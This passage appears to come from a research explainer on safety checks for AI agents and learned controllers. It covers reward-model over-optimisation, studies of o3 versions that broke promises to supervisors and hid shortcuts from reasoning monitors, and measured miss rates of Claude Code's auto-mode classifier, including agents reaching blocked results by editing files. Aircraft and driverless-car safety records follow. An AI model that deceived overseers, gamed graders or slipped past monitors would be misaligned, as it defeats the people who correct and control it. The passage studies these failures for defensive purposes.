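Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original policy. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. Beyond d = 7.4, the policy is worse than it was before training.

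Over-optimisation can also occur without training. Gao and colleagues found it when they generated many drafts and kept the one the proxy scored highest, so an agent that retries against a scoring checker faces the same risk.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences. The same formula fitted the results, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for the policy's tendency to write longer answers didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

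These experiments used older models and took another model's scores as the measure of true quality. They also measured average quality, so they don't show how often a policy learns a dangerous way to exploit its checker.

### Learning what graders reward

A policy may learn tricks that work on one particular checker. It may also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

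The researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt might not have worked, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

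In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding job. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at close to this 87% rate before it had trained on any of the documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

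Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This difference counts against the explanation that later versions simply believed the documents more. The tendency grew clearly in two of the four main coding tests, and the results were mixed in the other two.

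The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. The trend during o3's training is therefore firmer evidence than the size of any single gap.

Training models to cheat on tests strengthened the effect. In a comparison of coding styles, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

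These results don't measure how released models behave, because the o3 versions had no safety training. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. That is good news, but it doesn't by itself rule out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model would also avoid cheating wherever it expected a grader to penalise it.

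### Policies that lean on a safety filter

A policy trained with a sound run time assurance filter can't find an unsafe action that gets through, but it may stop avoiding unsafe actions itself. Suppose a car's policy is rewarded for arriving early, and the filter always brakes in time for a parked van. Since the car never crashes and braking earlier would delay it, the policy can get the most reward by holding its speed until the filter brakes.

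The filter keeps the car safe when its assumptions hold. Suppose they are false in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, for example because the road is wet. In 100,000 approaches, a policy that usually brakes early and needs the filter in 2 of every 100 would crash about twice, while a policy that always waits for the filter would crash 100 times. In the second policy, training has removed the early braking that protected the car when the filter failed.

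A penalty for each intervention can prevent this. If waiting for the filter saves two seconds and each second is worth one point, the policy scores higher by braking for itself whenever the penalty is above two points. Too large a penalty might make the car needlessly slow, because the policy would stay far from the filter's limits to avoid it.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to compare ways of using a filter, averaging each combination over ten random starts. They counted an agent as dependent if it needed the filter to behave safely and successfully after training. Dependence was more common with on-policy methods, which learn only from the policy's latest attempts, than with off-policy methods, which also reuse older experience.

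A later experiment supports training with the filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. When the researchers removed the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor drone. One measure of position error roughly doubled for the cart and tripled for the drone.

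This comparison removed the filter and the penalty together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Some of the loss may also reflect the policy's dependence on the filter, which, according to the paper, provides a safety floor in operation that the policy can exploit. In another version, the policy chose only the action, at a fixed interval. The filter overrode the pendulum's policy on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved much like a conventional controller. In that case, a perfect safety record would be very little evidence about the learned policy.

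Developers can test whether the policy depends on the filter by switching the filter off in a simulator after training. They can also track how often the filter intervenes. A rising rate on the same routes suggests that the policy is relying more on the filter.

### Can written reasoning serve as the slow layer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text looks like a ready-made slow layer because it takes extra time, it often contains a plan, and a person or another program can read it before the model acts.

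When a model uses chain of thought, the same network writes the reasoning and chooses the action. CaMeL's interpreter runs a plan exactly as written, but nothing forces a model to follow its own reasoning. It might write that it will ask the owner before deleting a folder, then delete it without asking.

Reading the text is still useful if the reasoning is complete and honest. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties:

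- **Legibility:** a person can follow the text.
- **Coverage:** it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer.
- **Faithfulness:** it reflects how the model actually reached the answer.

The paper's tests measure only the first two, and a clear, complete argument can still be a rationalisation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. The last is that the monitor catches the harm. This can fail even when the reasoning is faithful, for instance because the monitor is too weak.

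The o3 experiments give evidence both for and against relying on the model's written reasoning. In one example, a late version wrote that it would promise not to use the file-editing tool and then use it anyway, and called this "explicit deception". A monitor reading that text could have blocked the action. But in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came with no written reasoning about the grader.

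### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google described a case in which developers accidentally trained against a model's written reasoning. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading, had been applied to that reasoning as well as to the final answers. The training run was small and wasn't part of any production model, though the case is often linked to Gemini 4 Argon because it appears in that model's safety report.

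According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. Suppose a monitor catches every shortcut the model mentions and none of the others. Its miss rate would have risen from 11% to 36%. If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, the number getting past the monitor would have risen about fourfold:

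1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1.

In a similar comparison run at Google, where the reasoning was not visible, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although two runs are a small sample. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

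### Pressure that comes from ordinary training

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it from being changed by training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training answers to look good to a preference model may change the reasoning too.

Models are also gaining the ability to solve problems without writing the steps down and to control what their written reasoning shows. Both abilities make that reasoning a poor record of how a model solved a problem. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning shows. Cheng objects that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, which nobody knew at its release because the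 test didn't yet exist.

By November, OpenAI had concluded that its more intelligent models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI calls both abilities "imperfect proxies" for how easy a model is to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for the link with pretraining and asks all the leading companies to publish these measurements.

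Drawing on government testing, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

This makes written reasoning useful evidence about a model but a weak substitute for a separate slow layer. Finding a plan to deceive is important evidence, but finding none is less informative, and increasingly so as models get better at reasoning without text.

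### Training together or keeping checks apart

The best argument for training a policy with its checker is that the policy learns to stop proposing things the checker would refuse. If training removed exactly the 179 proposals that the checker blocked in the earlier example, and changed nothing else, no refusals would remain to cause failures, and 0.2% of the proposals that pass would still be bad. The agent would also spend less time on retries. The results in *Learning When to Act* and the first round of training in the table above support this argument.

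A sound checker is the safest kind to train against. A policy trained on a proof kernel's verdicts can't earn reward for an invalid proof unless it finds a bug in the kernel. But it can still exploit the specification. For example, a policy that writes the formal statement itself may learn to choose one that is trivially true, so developers need to set the statement beforehand.

Some training on written reasoning may help too. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding good reasoning steps could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor, so the model has none to exploit. It was tested on three models whose reasoning had been degraded by earlier training, including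 one trained against a monitor. It made the reasoning of all three easier to monitor. In other models, it made unsafe responses easier to predict. But reasoning can predict an output without causing it, so the method doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful.

Keeping some checks out of training helps developers tell whether a policy has improved or learned to evade its checker. If the checker refuses less often after the policy is trained against it, either could be the cause. A check that wasn't used in training can distinguish the two, provided it doesn't share the first checker's blind spots. Gao and colleagues could see the score fall only because they had a gold-standard model that the policy hadn't been trained against. Google detected the silent shortcuts because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

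Developers could instead keep retraining the checker on the tricks it misses. Similar retraining of KataGo did not stop new adversaries from beating it. Retraining may make tricks harder to find without removing the need for an independent check.

A check also stops being independent if developers keep responding to it. If they discard every training run that a held-out monitor flags, change the settings and start again, they are selecting for models that pass the monitor, even though no model is rewarded for passing it. Korbak and colleagues warn of this "evolutionary pressure" when people use monitors of written reasoning to find and fix flaws in training. The fixes may be worth making, but each one makes the monitor's later results a little less informative.

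Keeping a checker out of the reward prevents a policy from learning the checker's weaknesses by trial and error, but a reward-seeking policy can still adapt to what it has read about the checker. In Højmark and colleagues' work on reward-seeking, learning from documents what the grader rewarded was enough to change the models' behaviour. Developers who rely on a held-out check therefore also have reason to keep its details out of the training data.

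## Automatic approval of actions in coding agents: measurements from deployed systems

A coding agent is a language model that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. These agents commonly ask the user for permission before a risky action, so the user acts as the checker. Several companies now let a second language model make most of these decisions, and researchers have measured how often that model makes the wrong decision.

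The most thoroughly measured example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic introduced it because users accepted 93% of permission requests and many had stopped reading them closely, a problem called approval fatigue. Users could avoid the requests by turning off all checks or by running the agent in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. Sandboxes take work to set up and don't suit tasks that need network access. Anthropic's staff had also seen agents delete shared code branches after misreading an instruction and try to alter a live database.

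In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process, which runs each time the agent proposes an action.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check.
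2. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the check, because the user can review them later with version control, which records every change.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage reads the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. Its verdict is final.
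5. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decisions back to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The second stage runs only when the first refuses an action, so most actions never need the slower reasoning. It can overturn a refusal but not an approval, so adding it can reduce false alarms but not misses.

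Auto mode gives its classifier the user's messages and the exact actions the agent proposes. It removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might write something persuasive but false, such as that the user had already approved the action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as web page contents, because they may contain injected instructions. CaMeL hides untrusted text from its planning model for the same reason.

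If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, a classifier without these results can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic also tested giving the classifier the explanations and results, which made it worse at catching actions that went too far. When given only the proposed actions, the classifier missed the fewest of these but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

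### Fewer false alarms, more misses

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for each stage. The test included 52 "overeager" actions, which are attempts to help that go beyond what the user authorised. They came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

| Measurement | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
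| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, and 4% of the data leaks. Anthropic did not report how often the agent proposes overeager actions. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then in 10,000 actions the second stage lets one more overeager action through and avoids about 810 false alarms.

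The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier treated the clean-up request as permission for the force-push.

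Whether the user has consented to an action is harder to judge than whether the action is dangerous, because what a command will destroy is usually clear from the command, but the user's message may not make clear how much destruction they would accept. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Are people better at it?

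Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission requests. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%.

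The published figures also show how often the two agreed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier approved | 6 | 110 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two made correlated errors. Requiring both to approve each command would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

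The testers became less careful as they worked. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Outside the experiment, Claude Code users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness. Still, people may make better decisions when they have fewer and more meaningful requests to review.

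The experiment probably exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer would on a real project. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous and unrelated to the testers' requests, so the test included few of the questions about consent that are hardest for the classifier. Anthropic says that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

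In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from account holders who had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

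Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

The sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the sessions, and the company that sells the product ran the comparison. The percentages also don't show how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. If it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto sessions, there would be about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful auto sessions per 10,000, and auto mode would have no advantage.

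Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce a similar figure, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

Later security tests found attacks that got past the classifier, though its miss rate in one outside firm's tests fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

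### A test with ambiguous requests

The first independent study found a much higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. Many requests were deliberately vague about which items the agent should act on, and off-limits items had names similar to permitted ones. An answer key listed the permitted items for each request.

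The agent made or attempted 253 changes. Of these, 142 affected something that was off limits, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%. A language model labelled the changes. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would have changed the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Part of the problem was that the classifier doesn't check edits to files in the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 changes. In one example, the classifier blocked the agent's command to cancel another job, but deleting that job's entry from jobs.json would have had the same effect without any check. The agent often edited files because it couldn't find the command it expected, and it wasn't trying to evade the classifier. Allowing unchecked edits makes sense when a project contains only source code, but these files controlled running systems.

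Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70% of the forbidden ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. The overall miss rate was lower for requests concerning live systems than for those concerning development systems (75% versus 88%), but the false alarm rate was higher (35% versus 9%). Auto mode was therefore more cautious when more was at stake, but not much better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones.

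Auto mode made little difference to the results. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

### Why 17%, 81% and 11% can all be correct

These miss rates come from different sets of bad actions.

| Miss rate | Bad actions in the test | Could some skip the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 52 overeager actions that people had noticed in real sessions | Not in this measurement |
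| 81% | 142 actions on forbidden items, mostly after ambiguous requests | Yes, 51 of them did |
| 11% | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted by researchers | No |

A miss rate is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of plainly unauthorised actions and 75% of those where consent is ambiguous. Its overall miss rate is 11% if 9% of the bad actions are ambiguous, 17% if 17% are, and 70% if 93% are. The same classifier could therefore produce all three results.

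The 81% figure also includes the actions that skipped the classifier. They made up 36% of the bad actions, and auto mode missed all of them, so the total is

0.36 × 100% + 0.64 × 70% ≈ 81%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%. They designed their requests to be difficult, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. But the 17% may be too low even for ordinary work, because it includes only bad actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic also changed the classifier between March and August. A company therefore can't use any of these figures to predict how many bad actions will get through in its own work.

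### Rules that nobody had stated

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many of the errors in AmPermBench came from the requests. The researchers ran the tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of the bad actions, Qwen Code's missed 80% and Codex's missed 93%.

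However, 132 of the 143 bad actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of project tickets without saying whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the checker approved. A careful person with the same information couldn't have known the rule either, but might have asked.

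The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing limits and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's original miss rate differs from the 54% above because the classifier doesn't always give the same verdict. On three occasions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 bad actions. The improvement after stating the limits is much larger than this variation.

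A stronger checker model did not help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more bad actions. Claude Code missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to give a second-stage verdict, and the software counts a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false alarms on another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Stating the limits also improved the agents. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. In these tests, a better specification therefore prevented more harm than a better checker could have, because there were no forbidden actions left for a checker to block.

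Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Other errors occurred because the checker lacked the results of earlier actions. In a separate comparison across several models, including those results cut the checker's miss rate from 9% to 2% when the limits were clear. Those results showed, for example, who owned a job that the command identified only by number.

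This gives some idea of the drawbacks of Anthropic's design, but the test didn't include injected instructions, which are the main reason for hiding the results. The extra sentences also came from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete, whereas ordinary users would leave things out.

### Google's policy check

Google's Semantic governance policies, which entered public testing in November 2026, let companies write such limits in ordinary English. According to Google Cloud, a language model checks each tool call that an agent proposes against both the user's request and the company's rules. If the call fails either check, the system replaces it with a message explaining the refusal.

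If a company forbids automatic refunds above $75 and a customer asks for an $89 refund, the refund passes the first check because the customer asked for it, but it fails the second. In another of Google's examples, a user asks for a summary of a calendar and the agent tries to send an email. The email fails the first check even if the company has no rule about email.

Unlike Claude Code's check, Google's runs outside the agent, at a gateway between the agent and its model, so one set of rules can cover agents built on models from different companies. Google's judge also receives the conversation history, whereas Anthropic strips the agent's explanations from its classifier's input. The history may clarify a request, but it may also contain text that misleads the judge.

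Google hasn't published a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for the system. *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google plans to test it on AgentDojo, the benchmark often used for CaMeL. In *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026), a Google engineer warns that verdicts may vary and advises companies to first try their rules without enforcing them. The system doesn't check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them.

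The results with explicit limits suggest that written company rules could help a great deal if they cover the right cases. But an ordinary program can enforce a $75 limit exactly. A language model is more useful for rules that are hard to express in code, such as those that depend on whether a document contains unreleased financial results, and its miss rate matters most for these rules.

### How much review helps under attack

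*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how coding agents behave when they read material meant to mislead them. The benchmark ran six agents, all using the same underlying model, with various safeguards on and off. Programs checked separately whether each attack had worked and whether the agent had met the requirements of its real task.

| Safeguard | Successful attacks, off → on | Task requirements met, off → on |
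|---|---|---|
| A second model reviews permission requests | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| No network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only access | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |

The first row compares review with skipping approval, which the benchmark calls "auto-approve". That setting is not Claude Code's auto mode, and the reviewer was a different model from Anthropic's classifier. Each safeguard listed was tested on only two tasks, and the tasks differed between rows, so the results don't show which safeguard is best.

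Review by a second model reduced successful attacks overall, but its effect varied greatly between agents. In Claude Code, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 100% to 43%, with almost no change in the work completed. In Qwen Code, it fell from 90% to zero, but the share of task requirements met also fell, from 95% to 50%. In Codex, the share of successful attacks fell only from 97% to 82%. The same model reviewed requests from all six agents, so these differences probably depend on which actions each agent sends for review and what it does after a refusal.

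The simpler safeguards worked best when an agent could do its job without what they blocked. Cutting off the network stopped nearly all the attacks in tests, but it also stopped the agent from downloading software the task required. Forbidding particular commands slightly improved the agents' work, mainly because it blocked some actions that would have put secret keys into reports that weren't supposed to contain them.

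## Operating records from aircraft and driverless cars

Aircraft and driverless cars have longer operating records than Claude Code's auto mode, which is less than a year old. Fighter aircraft have carried an automatic safety layer since 2014, and driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles. Crashes are also easier to count than commands that go beyond what the user asked for.

### A system that takes over from the pilot

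The US Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. It backs up a human pilot, so its record is evidence about separate safety layers but not about learned policies.

The system predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre, a 5g pull-up with the wings level, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control only at the last moment when recovery is still possible, flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot.

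In the May 2016 dive mentioned earlier, the unconscious student's aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that a recorded voice told him to pull up and his instructor called him three times over the radio. He could not respond, so a system that only gave warnings would not have saved the aircraft. According to Aerospace Testing International, the F-35 version prompts the pilot first and takes over if the pilot does not respond.

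Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* gives the highest published count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had previously caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin attributes 26% of aircraft losses to such crashes, while AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to them. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist, said the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions on the F-16 models that first received it. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions.

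The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and real emergencies are rare. AFRL credited the system with ten saves by July 2020, in a fleet of about 600 aircraft. If every aircraft had carried it since late 2014 and flown 200 hours a year, the rate would be one save per 70,000 flight hours or so. At that rate, a system that pulled up needlessly once every 1,000 hours would interrupt pilots 70 times for each save. The system keeps such interruptions rare by waiting until the last moment to act, and the pilot can override it.

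Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy task, partly because mountains don't move. A pilot's disorientation also doesn't affect the terrain map, so the pilot and the system are unlikely to make the same mistake. Mid-air collisions are harder to prevent because the system also needs the other aircraft's position. AFRL had tested a version for both kinds of collision by 2017, but years later it still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft.

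Between December 2022 and September 2023, learned policies flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The tests included dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The policies had to stay within flight-safety limits, and pilots on board could switch them off but did not need to during the dogfights. This shows that the arrangement can work, but 21 flights are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if pilots intervened on none of them, the true rate could be as high as 13% of flights.

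### How Waymo's cars choose a path

In December 2025 Waymo described a system with four main parts.

1. A fast encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It identifies objects and supports quick reactions.
2. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, for example, the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
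3. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate possible trajectories for the car.
4. A separate validation layer checks those trajectories.

The models in Waymo's cars are distilled from larger ones that are too big to run there. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explains that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so Waymo uses its model for hints, not steering. The validation layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Neither account gives the layer's miss rate or false-alarm rate.

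The layer may also share some errors with the driving model, because the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for checking them.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

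| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% given chance alone, though even 85% would be a very large improvement.

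Waymo's researchers published an earlier analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo reports that this analysis found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, almost the same as the later results.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, has independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies have to report scrapes that most people wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of 736 incidents met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than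 human drivers and, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 81% fewer injury crashes.

The results for individual cities depend heavily on the comparison. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, and Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the districts where its cars drive most. Across the five areas, Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while its estimate of the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Most of the variation in its percentages therefore comes from the estimate for human drivers.

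The human drivers in that estimate include drunk and tired ones, so it measures improvement over current traffic rather than over an attentive driver. It also excludes freeways, and the cities in the comparison get little snow. Crash totals can also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as the driving around school buses that led to a federal investigation.

Rear-end crashes are a partial test of whether a cautious validation layer replaces some failures with others, because it might make a car brake without good reason and the driver behind might hit it. Overall, Waymo's cars have fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that they hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often. However, rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from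 human drivers. This larger share seems to fit the needless-braking explanation, and some of the remaining crashes may still happen for that reason.

### NVIDIA's two systems in one Mercedes

NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end model does the main driving, while a conventional, hand-engineered system runs in parallel as a safety layer. NVIDIA says this "classical stack" has its own perception and planning. This should make the two systems less likely to make the same errors, although both still depend on the car's sensors.

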